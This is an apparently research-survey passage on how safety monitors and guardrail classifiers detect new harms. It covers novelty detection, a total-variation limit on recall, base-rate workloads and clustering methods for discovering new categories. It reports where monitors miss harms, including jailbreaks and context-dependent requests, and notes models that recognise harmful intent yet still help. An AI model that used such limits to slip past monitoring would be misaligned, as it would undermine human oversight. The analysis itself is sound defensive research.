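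These failures are not due to the formulas alone. Mahalanobis distance and a relative version of it lead a standard image benchmark when the embeddings come from a vision transformer, according to *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025). Results on text also vary widely by task. The detector in *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) uses the embeddings of individual tokens instead of averaging them. At 95% recall, its false positive rate was 4.67% on a summarisation task and 70.37% on a translation task, both improvements on earlier work.

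Ganguly and colleagues' method, T3, did far better than the older scores. It checks how a message's neighbourhood overlaps with those of safe examples in three embedding spaces. When tested on a set of offensive tweets, it wrongly flagged only 2% of safe prompts. But this test made T3 look better than it is, because the safe examples were mostly instructions to an assistant, and a detector that could only tell tweets from instructions would also have scored well. On OR-Bench, where safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark, T3 wrongly flagged 22 to 25% of safe prompts, against 15% for a small version of Llama Guard 3. On pairs of preferred and rejected chatbot responses, which often differed by a few words, none of the methods tested did much better than guessing.

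The most direct evidence about safety monitors comes from Ming and colleagues, who encountered six new threats in real traffic. Three were new jailbreak techniques, ways of disguising a forbidden request, and three were harm categories that their guardrail had not covered. For comparison, they ran *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which uses Mahalanobis distance to decide when to retrain. Its detector flagged no examples in two of the new categories, misinformation about territorial sovereignty and misinformation that could cause physical harm. It flagged 20 to 60% of examples as anomalous in the third category, help with gambling, and in the jailbreaks. The test was hard for AdaptiveGuard because it was designed and tested for jailbreaks, whose wording is often strange, but a missing harm category need not involve strange wording. Ming and colleagues add that such gaps are discovered mainly through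 customers, even though their own system also computes a nearest-neighbour score.

Another option is to ask a general language model whether a message fits any listed category. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found that models became worse at spotting out-of-scope requests as the list grew longer and its labels broader. Today's models are much stronger, but broad labels probably still make the task harder, and safety taxonomies contain many of them, such as "non-violent crimes".

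### Whether a more accurate classifier helps

A simpler suggestion is to build a better ordinary classifier. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found that, on small image datasets, models with higher closed-set accuracy (accuracy on inputs that all belong to known categories) also detected unfamiliar images better. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that Sagar Vaze, a co-author of that paper, had argued with others in 2022 that a good closed-set classifier with a threshold on its logits was sufficient.

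A classifier that separates known categories well could plausibly also detect unfamiliar inputs well, because it has usually learned informative features, which such inputs tend to activate weakly. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) lend this some support in *COSTARR*, where they concede that OpenMax and a related method were not much better than a good closed-set classifier. But on large datasets the correlation between classification accuracy and detection of unfamiliar inputs reversed, and later methods beat the simple threshold by a clear margin.

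*COSTARR* offers an explanation for the limit. A classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the embedding's features. Training pushes many weights towards zero because those features don't help to recognise the category. An unknown input may have very unusual values in those features, but they barely affect the logit. In one example from an image classifier, members of a category had an average logit of 8.96, compared with 8.14 for the unknown images most confidently mistaken for it. A score that also compared the full embedding with the category's average embedding separated the two groups much better, at 0.65 and 0.37.

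This is a serious problem for the marketplace, because nothing about keeping a borrower's identity card helps to tell drugs from weapons or gambling. A classifier trained on those categories is therefore unlikely to give that detail much weight, even if it is perfectly accurate on them. A separate general-purpose embedding model may retain the detail, which is one argument for computing novelty outside the classifier, as Ming and colleagues do. Ganguly and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning a language model for a task broke up the clusters that had made unfamiliar text easy to spot. No novelty score can pick out the loan advertisements, however, if the embedding places them among the ordinary ones.

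### Novelty is not harm

Ganguly and colleagues treat text that differs from typical safe text as a sign of danger. They argue that adversarial prompts must deviate from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses, so a detector with a model of normal text does not also need a model of harmful text. That may be reasonable for a jailbreak written in code symbols, but as a general rule it conflates being unusual with being harmful, and a message can be either without the other.

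| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | The first illegal loan advertisement | The first advertisement for a new phone |
| Familiar | Another online casino | Another second-hand bicycle |

Only the top-left cell, where inputs are both novel and harmful, counts as a discovery. A perfect novelty detector also flags the harmless inputs in the rest of the top row, and a perfect harm classifier also flags the known harms in the rest of the left column.

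*Trust The Typical* tested detectors using mathematics problems as the "safe" data and text about philosophy, literature or cooking as the outliers. Nearly all the detectors performed extremely well, even the older ones, but they were detecting a change of subject. This is useful for a mathematics tutor that should stay on topic, but off-topic text such as a recipe is not necessarily harmful.

The benign category makes the confusion worse. It covers everything people talk about that isn't forbidden, whereas dog breeds or bird species form fairly compact groups. No training set samples more than a small part of it, so new benign subjects will keep appearing, probably far more often than new harms. Ming and colleagues have people judge whether a group of unfamiliar messages is a new harm, benign drift or noise.

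### The base rates

How much work this leaves for people depends on how rare new harms are. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 messages, of which 10,000 are novel and 100 of those are harmful. The novelty detector flags 90% of novel messages and 5% of familiar ones. A harm classifier then checks the flagged messages with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the detector's.

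| Messages | Total | Flagged as novel | Also judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel and harmful | 100 | 90 | 72 |
| Novel and benign | 9,900 | 8,910 | 446 |
| Familiar | 990,000 | 49,500 | 2,475 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 58,500 | about 2,990 |

The novelty detector alone produces 58,500 flags, of which 90, or 0.15%, are novel harms. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each flag would need about 490 hours. Most of the flags are familiar messages, so a lower false positive rate would help a great deal, but a perfect novelty detector would still flag 10,000 messages, of which 100, or 1%, are harms. Adding the harm verdict to the original detector raises the share from 0.15% to 2.4% and cuts the review to about 25 hours, but misses 18 of the 90 harms.

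These assumptions are optimistic. A 5% false positive rate is close to the better of Hofmann and colleagues' two results, and most of the scores that Ganguly and colleagues tested on harmful text did much worse. The table also counts every familiar message as harmless. If 1% of them were listed harms, the two filters together would pass roughly 370 more messages, although the classifier's category label might let reviewers set many aside.

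Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If the overall rates stay the same, the detector catches 90 of the 100 novel harms and the classifier would catch 80, so both would flag between 70 and 80 of them. Dependence has little effect on how many novel harms are caught, but it can greatly change the number of false alarms. Applied to all the traffic, the harm classifier would wrongly flag 49,995 harmless messages. Anywhere from none to all of these could be among the 58,410 harmless messages that the novelty detector flags. In the worst case, novel harms make up only about 0.16% of the messages flagged by both, almost the same share as with the novelty detector alone.

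Some overlap is likely because classifiers have had the least training on unfamiliar text, as Llama Guard 2's many false alarms on code interpreter requests suggest. If the harm classifier wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless messages that reached it, instead of 5%, reviewers would face about 11,750 flags, and 0.6% of them would be novel harms. Its recall may also be lower than 80% for a harm it never trained on. At 45%, the figure for copyright in Islam and Surdeanu's held-out-category test, only about 40 novel harms would remain, or 0.35% of the flags. To estimate the real workload, an operator should therefore measure the harm classifier's errors on a sample of messages that the novelty detector has flagged, because the classifier's error rate on ordinary traffic could be badly misleading.

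## When a new harm looks like ordinary content

Suppose two loan advertisements appear on the marketplace. Both offer same-day cash with no paperwork and give a phone number. One comes from a licensed lender and the other from the illegal lender, who this time does not mention the weekly interest or the borrower's identity card. Nothing in the advertisements lets a harm classifier distinguish them. A novelty detector whose training data included lawful loan advertisements can't distinguish them either, because the illegal advertisement fits its known benign category.

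Researchers can't easily tell how common this is, because they tend to find harms that are recognizable from the text. Wu and colleagues discovered usury on Twitter because a language model could infer from the posts what the lenders were offering. The researchers would have missed usurious posts that read like a bank's.

### The limit on recall

Let P be the distribution of lawful loan advertisements and Q the distribution of illegal ones. The total variation distance between them is

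TV(P, Q) = max_A |Q(A) − P(A)| = ½ Σ_x |Q(x) − P(x)|

where x is a single text and A is any set of texts. The distance is 0 if both kinds of lender produce the same texts equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

A classifier that sees only the text amounts to a choice of which texts to flag. If A is the set it flags, its recall is Q(A) and its false positive rate is P(A). The gap between the two cannot exceed the largest gap for any set, so

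recall ≤ false positive rate + TV(P, Q)

If the distance between the new harm and ordinary content is 0.3, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate has a recall of at most 31%. In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) applies this standard inequality to detectors of AI-written essays. If the distance between AI-written and human-written work is 0.05, a detector with a 1% false positive rate catches at most 6% of the AI-written work. The limit holds for a harm score, a novelty score or any combination of the two, because a monitor computes all of them from the same text.

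As an example, suppose that every loan advertisement uses one of three wordings.

| Wording | Share of lawful advertisements | Share of illegal advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| States an interest rate | 45% | 15% |
| Promises same-day cash | 45% | 45% |
| Promises no paperwork | 10% | 40% |

The differences are 30, 0 and 30 percentage points, and half their sum is 30, so the distance is 0.3. A classifier that flags every "no paperwork" advertisement has a recall of 40% and a false positive rate of 10%, and that gap of 30 points is the largest the distance allows. An operator who tolerates only 1% false positives could flag a random tenth of the "no paperwork" advertisements, but would catch only 4% of the illegal lenders' advertisements. No rule does better, because no wording is more than four times as common among illegal lenders as among lawful ones. The 31% is therefore only an upper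 limit on recall, and the best possible classifier may fall far below it.

The choice of P matters a great deal. Most benign posts on the marketplace are about things like bicycles, so the distance between illegal loan advertisements and benign posts in general is close to 1, and the limit then rules out almost nothing. If lawful loans make up 1% of benign posts, a classifier that blocks every loan advertisement has perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1%. It has also shut out every lawful lender. Garland gives a version of the inequality for subgroups that exposes this:

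false positive rate in the subgroup ≥ recall − TV(subgroup, harmful)

At a distance of 0.3, a classifier that catches 80% of illegal loan advertisements must wrongly flag at least half of the lawful ones.

Operators rarely know the distance. Garland points out that if a classifier has accuracy a on a balanced sample, the distance is at least 2a − 1. But low accuracy doesn't mean the distance is small, because the classifier may be poor. For a missing category, the operator doesn't have the labelled examples needed to measure accuracy.

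### Why context helps and re-encoding does not

A better embedding cannot raise the limit. Suppose φ turns each text into a vector. Any rule that flags certain vectors flags the texts that φ maps to them, so a classifier that takes the text itself as input could already apply the same rule. If φ maps different texts to the same vector, some rules are lost. Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that the overlap is a property of the statistical experiment, not of the classifier. A better embedding can still bring a classifier closer to the limit, and most real classifiers probably have plenty of room to improve.

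Giving the classifier more context can raise the limit but cannot lower it, because the classifier can always ignore the addition. In this case, adding the public register of licensed lenders would raise the limit to nearly 100%. Other additions, such as the hour at which the post appeared, might not help at all.

Tests of safety classifiers suggest that context often helps. In *Poly-Guard*, classifiers judged conversations more reliably than single requests. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested how well classifiers could predict from the prompt alone whether a whole exchange was harmful. Four fine-tuned classifiers scored F1s of only 0.53 to 0.54. Their training had also included the responses, so a classifier trained only on prompts might do better.

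The missing information may be details of the speaker's situation, specialist knowledge that the reader lacks, or a pattern across many messages.

### The speaker's situation

Some harms depend on facts outside the text, such as whether a lender has a licence, whether a country allows surrogacy advertisements, or whether a book is under copyright. In other cases, the speaker is in danger. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, describe a child who asks a chatbot for help with homework about volcanoes. She mentions that her arm has been sore since the night before, and that her mother's boyfriend loses his temper when she gets things wrong.

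Egal and Taskin looked for a category that would cover this message. They collected 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks, including those of Llama Guard, OpenAI and Microsoft, and could reliably code the definitions of 144.

| What the definition describes | Categories |
|---|---|
| The model's output | 104 |
| The user's intent | 25 |
| The user's condition, or effects on the user | 15 |

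None of the 144 covers a user reporting that someone else is harming them. Even in the last row, 10 of the 15 treat the AI system as the source of the harm. Child abuse appears on many of the lists, but as something a model must not encourage or a user must not seek.

They also wrote five messages based on research into how children disclose abuse, and sent them to six consumer chatbots in August 2026. None of the 30 replies asked an open, non-leading question, the kind that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognised the harm when a child described the abuse of a named friend and asked how to keep it secret. None recognised it when a child only hinted at distress, or when a child mentioned violence at home while doing homework. The sample is small, and the two researchers scored the replies themselves.

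Adding a category to the list would not be enough. The child's message is not itself harmful, and blocking it makes matters worse. Notifying a parent may alert the abuser. These messages are also hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints, because children often say that a parent yelled at them, whether their home is safe or dangerous. Egal and Taskin expect a sensitive classifier to flag thousands of ordinary complaints, and they chose not to propose one.

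### Specialist knowledge

Sometimes a text contains everything a classifier needs to detect the harm, but only an expert would notice it. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset, to allow for risk. The request is therefore for ways to mislead people about what the assets are worth, but a general classifier may not flag it.

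To train a classifier for such cases, Choi and colleagues gathered 2,646 technical terms in finance, medicine and law from Wikipedia. They had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around each term and added harmless prompts on similar subjects. Three other language models labelled the prompts. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, on the resulting test set.

| Classifier | Finance | Medicine | Law | All |
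|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 93.3 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 84.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 71.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

When Choi and colleagues left out the specialist training data, ExpGuard's overall score fell to 85.3, about the same as WildGuard's. Knowledge of the three fields seems to add about eight points. This estimate may be too high, because the same procedure produced the training and test data. The procedure also generated harmful and harmless prompts in different ways, so a classifier could have learned to tell them apart by style. Experts checked only the finance labels.

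*Poly-Guard* reduces the style problem by rewriting each harmful text into a harmless one on the same topic. Recall on its finance texts ranged from 0% for several classifiers to 86% for one IBM classifier. So however similar the harmful and harmless texts are, many classifiers perform far below the limit set by that similarity, and better training could help them.

ExpGuard's method is interesting for discovery because it starts from a list of terms rather than harms, so nobody had to think of concealed haircuts in advance. But people chose the three fields, and Choi and colleagues kept a harmful prompt only if at least two of the three labelling models agreed on which of 13 harm categories it belonged to. A harm outside those categories would probably have been mislabelled or discarded.

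### A pattern across messages

In a romance scam, the scammer may spend weeks building trust before asking for money, and most of the messages are friendly. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested three moderation tools on 250 synthetic conversations from these early stages, each lasting seven days. Human experts reviewed 40% of them for realism. Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of conversations about tax scams, which are full of threats and urgency, but only 2% of the romance conversations, and those flags were mistakes triggered by innocent remarks. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the romance conversations, also entirely by mistake. It classified one affectionate joke about awkwardness as harassment.

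The tools judged one message at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would do with the whole conversation. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a classifier that also processes each prompt separately missed some prompts that were harmless alone but harmful in a wider conversation.

Several messages from one source can reveal a difference that is too small to detect in any single message. In the example of the three wordings, assume that the monitor receives 20 advertisements from each lender, and that every lender picks a wording at random each time, in the proportions given above. If the monitor flags any lender with six or more "no paperwork" advertisements, it will catch 87% of the illegal lenders and wrongly flag 1.1% of the lawful ones. With single advertisements and a similar false positive rate, it caught 4%.

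*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the general result that the total variation distance approaches 1 exponentially as the number of independent samples grows. Independence is a strong assumption, though. A lender who posts one text 20 times gives the monitor only one observation. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) adds that the words in a single document aren't independent samples either. The monitor must also identify which messages belong together, which is difficult when the misuse is visible only across accounts.

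### Harmless text that looks harmful

The overlap also causes classifiers to flag safe content as harmful. XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, measures these errors with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A classifier that flagged all 450 prompts would have an F1 of 0.62.

Current systems do much better than that. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, report an F1 of 0.958 for their best classifier, 0.945 for WildGuard, 0.920 for GPT-5.4 and 0.836 for Llama Guard 4. If these scores cover all 450 prompts, the best classifier wrongly flagged at most about 18 safe prompts, or 7% of them, while Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged at most 78.

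XSTest is now fairly easy for the best classifiers, but real conversations are still hard. On ToxicChat, a set of messages from actual users, the highest F1 in the same comparison was 0.743. Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to fix using the text alone. For example, *GLiGuard* flagged a question about whether a dead body tied up with rope would float. The test's annotators had labelled it safe, but either a crime novelist or a murderer could ask it.

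An operator worried about new harms may be tempted to lower the threshold for flagging. With the three wordings, this has the following effect.

| Advertisements flagged | Illegal ones caught | Lawful ones wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten "no paperwork" | 4% | 1% |
| All "no paperwork" | 40% | 10% |
| Those and all "same-day cash" | 85% | 55% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The two columns never differ by more than 30 points. Recall and the false positive rate both rise by 45 points from the second row to the third, because the two kinds of lender promise same-day cash equally often.

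NVIDIA's Aegis classifier comes in a "permissive" version and a stricter "defensive" one. On *Poly-Guard*'s finance texts, the defensive version had a recall of 61%, against 32% for the permissive one. It also had a higher F1 on Choi and colleagues' specialist prompts (82.9 against 70.5), but a lower F1 on XSTest (77.7 against 80.3). A stricter classifier is unlikely to miss more unsafe prompts, so the lower XSTest score almost certainly comes from false alarms.

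### Can reasoning models infer the intent?

A strong reasoning model might be able to work out what someone wants from small clues, as people often do. Some of the best evidence comes from Ferrao and colleagues, who asked people to describe the user's aim in 1,275 difficult prompts, then trained an eight-billion-parameter model to reason about the aim before giving a verdict. The model's average F1 on five benchmarks was 0.749 before training. Rewarding correct verdicts raised it to 0.818, and also rewarding accurate descriptions of the aim raised it to 0.836. GPT-5.4, without special training, scored 0.815.

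In the same study, two people judging the same prompt agreed only moderately on whether it was harmful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Ferrao and colleagues chose prompts because they were difficult for a classifier, and people may also have disagreed about what counts as harm. Still, the result suggests that in many hard cases, even a careful human reader can't tell from the prompt alone whether it is harmful.

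A model may not use the context it has. In *GuardianBench*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture of a household scene and asked whether an instruction was safe to carry out. Each scene came with one safe and one unsafe instruction, and neither the scene nor the instruction looked dangerous by itself. For example, lighting a scented candle on the coffee table was fine, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill next to the curtains was a fire hazard. On average, 13 models got both answers right for 24.1% of the scenes, mostly because they approved everything.

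The version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering got 38.6% of the pairs right, compared with 29.2% for the ordinary version. It caught more hazards (48% instead of 33%) but approved fewer safe instructions (84% instead of 92%), so it was more cautious as well as more accurate. The test included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and models available at the end of 2026 may do considerably better.

Two other results concern models that answer requests rather than monitor them. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that models avoided fulfilling explicit harmful requests 95 to 100% of the time, but did so less reliably when they had to infer the harmful aim. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models could recognise harmful intent and still help. A monitor does not have to complete the user's task, so the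 second problem may affect it less.

A model that sees only the advertisement is subject to the limit, however well it reasons. It can avoid the limit by obtaining more information. Schnell notes that an interrogator who chooses each question based on the previous answers can bring out differences that a finished text does not contain. Asking the child with the sore arm an open question would do this, as would asking a lender for a licence number and checking it. But if illegal lending is missing from its taxonomy, the monitor would first have to work out, without being told, that licences matter. A strong model might do this, but none of these experiments tested it.

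## Grouping unexplained inputs into candidate categories

In the base-rate example, the novelty detector left reviewers with 58,500 flagged messages in no particular order. If software sorted them into groups first, a reviewer could read a few messages from each group and judge the group as a whole. Grouping can also reveal harms that reviewers might miss when reading messages one at a time. For example, forty loan offers with the same odd repayment terms look more suspicious together than any one of them does alone.

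### Two versions of the task

Let D_L be a set of labelled posts whose categories form the set Y_L, and D_U a set of unlabelled posts whose true categories, which nobody has recorded, form the set Y_U. The task is to sort D_U into clusters that match Y_U. The two main versions differ in what they assume about the sets:

- novel class discovery: Y_L ∩ Y_U = ∅
- generalized category discovery: Y_L ⊂ Y_U

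The second definition comes from *Generalized Category Discovery* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022). It fits the marketplace, where Y_L is drugs, weapons, gambling and benign, and Y_U contains these plus illegal lending.

An operator could try to turn the second version into the first by using the existing classifier to remove every post it assigns to a known category. This would also remove any loan advertisements misclassified as gambling, even though the operator is looking for them. Gambling posts that the classifier missed would remain and might be mistaken for a new category.

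Read strictly, Y_L ⊂ Y_U requires every known category to appear in the pool, so a pool collected during a week without weapons posts would violate it. He et al. require only that the two sets overlap, which is more realistic.

Most of the early research used images. Novel class discovery began with DTC, according to He and colleagues, a 2019 method that adapted a clustering algorithm to use what a model had learned from labelled categories. RankStats (2020) added a stage of training on all the images, ignoring their labels, to reduce the bias toward known categories. UNO (2021) trained on labelled and unlabelled images together, using the model's prediction for one altered copy of an image as the target for another copy. In a test with 80 known and 20 new kinds of image, DTC grouped 67% of the new images correctly, RankStats 75% and UNO 85%, according to *When and How Does Known Class Help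 Discover Unknown Ones?* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2023). All three methods assumed that every unlabelled image belonged to a new category. Vaze and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2022, and another group independently proposed an equivalent task under the name "open-world semi-supervised learning".

### Learning an embedding

Earlier methods usually had a classifier with one output per category. Vaze and colleagues argue that such outputs, which start untrained, tend to overfit to the labelled categories. Their method instead fine-tunes an embedding model and clusters the embeddings directly, without a classifier.

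The adjustment uses two contrastive losses, which are training objectives that pull some pairs of embeddings together and push others apart. The unsupervised loss needs no labels. The method makes two altered versions of each item, for example two crops of one photograph, and computes

L_u(i) = −log [ exp(z_i · z_i′ / τ) / Σ_{n≠i} exp(z_i · z_n / τ) ]

where z_i and z_i′ are the embeddings of the two versions, the sum runs over the other items in the training batch, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes close items from distant ones. The loss is small when the two versions are much closer to each other than to anything else.

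If a loan advertisement has a similarity of 0.8 to its own paraphrase and 0.2 to a bicycle advertisement, and τ is 0.1, the fraction is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e²), or 0.998, and the loss is almost zero. Adding a second loan advertisement with a similarity of 0.7 to the first lowers the fraction to 0.73 and raises the loss to 0.32, so training pushes the two loan advertisements apart, although they belong together. Groups can still form, because two advertisements with nearly the same paraphrases are hard to separate. But this loss alone does not train the model to place two very differently worded loan offers together.

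The supervised loss does that for known categories:

L_s(i) = −(1/|N(i)|) Σ_{q∈N(i)} log [ exp(z_i · z_q / τ) / Σ_{n≠i} exp(z_i · z_n / τ) ]

Here N(i) is the set of other items in the batch with the same label as i. Two gambling posts now attract each other even if one is about poker and the other about football. The total loss for a batch B, of which B_L is the labelled part, is

L = (1 − λ) Σ_{i∈B} L_u(i) + λ Σ_{i∈B_L} L_s(i)

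The weight λ sets how much the labels count. Both losses are still in use, and *Relational Retrieval* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines them with λ set to 0.35.

### Semi-supervised k-means

The second stage assigns items to clusters. Ordinary k-means alternates between assigning each item to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its items. Vaze and colleagues change it so that labelled items cannot leave their own category:

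1. Place one centre at the average of each labelled category.
2. Add a centre for each new category, choosing unlabelled items that tend to be far from the existing centres.
3. Assign each unlabelled item to the nearest centre, and keep every labelled item in its own cluster.
4. Move each centre to the average of its items, and repeat the last two steps until nothing changes.

Suppose an embedding has only one dimension. The labelled gambling posts are at 1 and 2, and the labelled drug posts are at 9 and 10. The unlabelled posts are at 1.5, 9.5, 5 and 5.2, and the last two are loan advertisements. The first two centres start at 1.5 and 9.5. If there is a third centre, it starts at 5 or 5.2, because the other two unlabelled posts are already at the first two centres.

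| Cluster | With three clusters | With two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 1, 1.5, 2 (centre 1.5) | 1, 1.5, 2, 5, 5.2 (centre 2.94) |
| Drugs | 9, 9.5, 10 (centre 9.5) | 9, 9.5, 10 (centre 9.5) |
| New | 5, 5.2 (centre 5.1) | |

With three clusters, the loans form their own group. With two, they join gambling, which is slightly nearer than drugs, and move its centre to 2.94, beyond all the labelled gambling posts. This shifts the border between gambling and drugs from 5.5 to 6.22, so a later post at 6 would count as gambling instead of drugs. The result depends entirely on the number of clusters, which is hard to choose.

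K-means also assigns every item to a cluster, including outliers. If we add a harmless outlier at 20, such as an advertisement for a church organ, and use three clusters, the third centre now has an 81% chance of starting there. This is because the standard rule picks items with probability proportional to their squared distance from the nearest centre. The advertisement then gets its own cluster, and the loans are grouped with gambling again. A fourth cluster would give the advertisement and the loans one each, but real traffic contains many harmless outliers, and each could take up a cluster.

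On photographs of birds, the 2022 method correctly grouped 48.7% of images from new species, compared with 32.1% for plain k-means on embeddings from the same kind of pretrained model. The 2026 method from Xu and colleagues correctly grouped 64.8%. An image counts as correct if its cluster matches its true category under the best overall pairing of clusters and categories. On new car models, the 2022 method scored 29.9%, k-means 13.8% and the 2026 method 57.8%. All three methods were given the true number of categories in these tests.

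### What known categories contribute

Any collection of texts can be divided in many ways. Marketplace posts, for example, could be grouped by product, language, price or punctuation. A labelled set in which drugs, weapons and gambling each include posts in several languages is evidence that posts should be grouped by product rather than language. It also shows how broad the categories should be. Vaze and colleagues point out that the same photographs of cars could be labelled by manufacturer, model or variant, and that nothing in the images makes one of these correct.

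Without such guidance, a system can group inputs sensibly but differently from their existing categories, as *Agentic Clustering* (2026) shows. Its language-model agents propose, criticise and revise clusters. On 18,331 posts from 20 internet newsgroups, the second-largest cluster was commentary on US politics, law and policy. Only 33% of its posts came from the general politics newsgroup. The rest included arguments about encryption law from a cryptography group and about Gulf War casualties from an atheism group.

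Xu and colleagues use known categories more directly, as reference points. They score each item's similarity to every known category, and train the model to give similar scores to neighbouring items that probably belong to new categories. A loan advertisement might score 0.6 for gambling, 0.5 for benign and 0.1 for drugs, and other loan advertisements should score about the same. When they removed this component, accuracy on new bird species fell from 64.8% to 61.5%.

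Sun and colleagues worked out mathematically when known categories help. Their simplest example has four unlabelled objects: a red cube, a red sphere, a blue cube and a blue sphere. The goal is to group them by colour. Objects of the same colour have a link of strength c, and objects of the same shape have a link of strength s. Without known categories, the objects group by whichever link is stronger, so if s is greater than c, they group by shape.

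- Labelled red cylinders fix this. They are linked to both red objects, which strengthens colour. If c is 0.10 and s is 0.12, a link of about 0.03 between the cylinders and the red objects is enough.
- Labelled grey cylinders make no difference, because they share neither a colour nor a shape with the other objects.
- Labelled grey cubes can do damage. Even when c is somewhat greater than s, so that the objects would have grouped correctly by themselves, the cubes strengthen shape and the objects group by that instead.

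On the marketplace, colour could stand for the business and shape for the language. If every labelled gambling post happens to be in Spanish, the model may learn, even from correct labels, that Spanish is what those posts have in common. It would then tend to cluster Spanish loan offers with other Spanish posts and English loan offers elsewhere.

For the general case, Sun and colleagues derive a limit on the error that, apart from an approximation term, is proportional to

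Σ_i T_i (1 − κ_i²)

where T_i measures how much information about new category i the embedding lacks, and κ_i, the coverage, measures how well the knowledge from known categories matches what is lacking. If coverage is 0.9, only 19% of the original term remains. If it is 0.5, 75% remains, so known categories that are only loosely relevant may not help much.

### When labels make the grouping worse

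In Sun and colleagues' own experiments, the labels on known images evidently helped to group new ones, while the known images without labels did not. In the test with 80 known and 20 new kinds of image, their method grouped 85.9% of the new images correctly. A version trained on the new images alone grouped 72.7% correctly, and adding the known images without their labels lowered this to 68.9%.

In *Supervised Knowledge May Hurt Novel Class Discovery Performance*, Li, Otholt and colleagues (2023) varied how similar the known and new categories were. For high similarity, both came from the same broad groups. A model might learn from pineapples and strawberries, for example, then sort pears and jackfruit. For low similarity, they came from different groups, such as flowers and fruit. The table gives UNO's accuracy on two sets of new categories, using the same images of known categories with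 and without their labels.

| Similarity of known categories | First set, no labels | First set, labels | Second set, no labels | Second set, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 79.6% | 83.9% | 89.2% | 88.4% |
| Medium | 79.7% | 81.0% | 85.2% | 82.0% |
| Low | 80.3% | 77.2% | 85.3% | 77.5% |

When similarity was low, labels lowered UNO's score by three to eight points. Two other methods scored higher without labels than with them at every level of similarity. The effect of labels depends on the method as well as the data. On the same split of another dataset, with 50 known and 50 new categories, labels raised the score of Sun and colleagues' method by almost 11 points and lowered UNO's by about two.

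This is a problem for monitoring, because the most important harms to discover may be the ones least like those already on the list. An operator can choose how much to rely on the labels, and Li and colleagues propose a score to guide that choice, called pseudo transfer flow, which can be computed without labels for the new categories. The operator clusters the unlabelled items under each of two models, one trained with labels and one without, and the score measures how distinct the clusters are. In all four settings where the difference in accuracy was larger than the noise, the model with the higher score was also more accurate. In the low-similarity setting, giving the labels a weight of 25% worked better than using them fully or not at all.

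For the marketplace, a low-effort version of this would be to group the posts twice, with and without the labels, and look for groups that appear in only one of the two results. A cluster of loan advertisements that disappears when the labels are added could be more useful to a reviewer than a slightly better average score.

### Grouping text with a language model

As with novelty detection, most research on text studies user intents. Recent systems ask a language model about the cases that embeddings handle badly.

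GLEAN is one of these. Zou, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *GLEAN*, first cluster the embeddings with k-means and measure how uncertain each assignment is. They take the most uncertain texts, 500 by default, and ask the language model to do three things:

1. For each uncertain text, pick the most similar text from a set of candidates drawn from nearby clusters.
2. Write a name and a description for each cluster, based on the examples closest to its centre.
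3. For each uncertain text, pick the description that fits it best.

The system trains on these answers to move each uncertain text's embedding closer to those of its chosen partner and description. It repeats this several times, and the final grouping uses only the improved embeddings and k-means. A full run with GPT-4o-mini cost less than a dollar.

Wang, Yang and Lin (2025), in *NILC*, put the language model inside the clustering step. It summarises each cluster in a sentence, and the embedding of that sentence serves as a second centre. A text x then goes to the cluster k with the lowest cost,

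‖x − μ_k‖² + α [1 − cos(x, θ_k)] + β cos(x, θ_nbr(k))

where μ_k is the ordinary centre, θ_k is the embedded summary and θ_nbr(k) is the nearest other summary. When some labelled examples are available, they supply starting centres for known intents and add a further pull toward them. NILC also has the language model rewrite ambiguous texts. "Confusion regarding laziness", for example, became a question about laziness in functional programming languages such as Haskell. The system keeps a rewrite only if it lowers the cost.

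The next table compares overall accuracy with that of the 2022 method adapted to text. Figures should not be compared between the two papers, because even the 2022 method's scores differ greatly between them.

| Dataset | Intents | 2022 method, GLEAN's tests | GLEAN | 2022 method, NILC's tests | NILC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC | 150 | 82.3% | 91.5% | 76.4% | 91.9% |
| BANKING | 77 | 69.6% | 77.0% | 56.4% | 81.1% |
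| StackOverflow | 20 | 81.6% | 84.1% | 65.3% | 87.3% |

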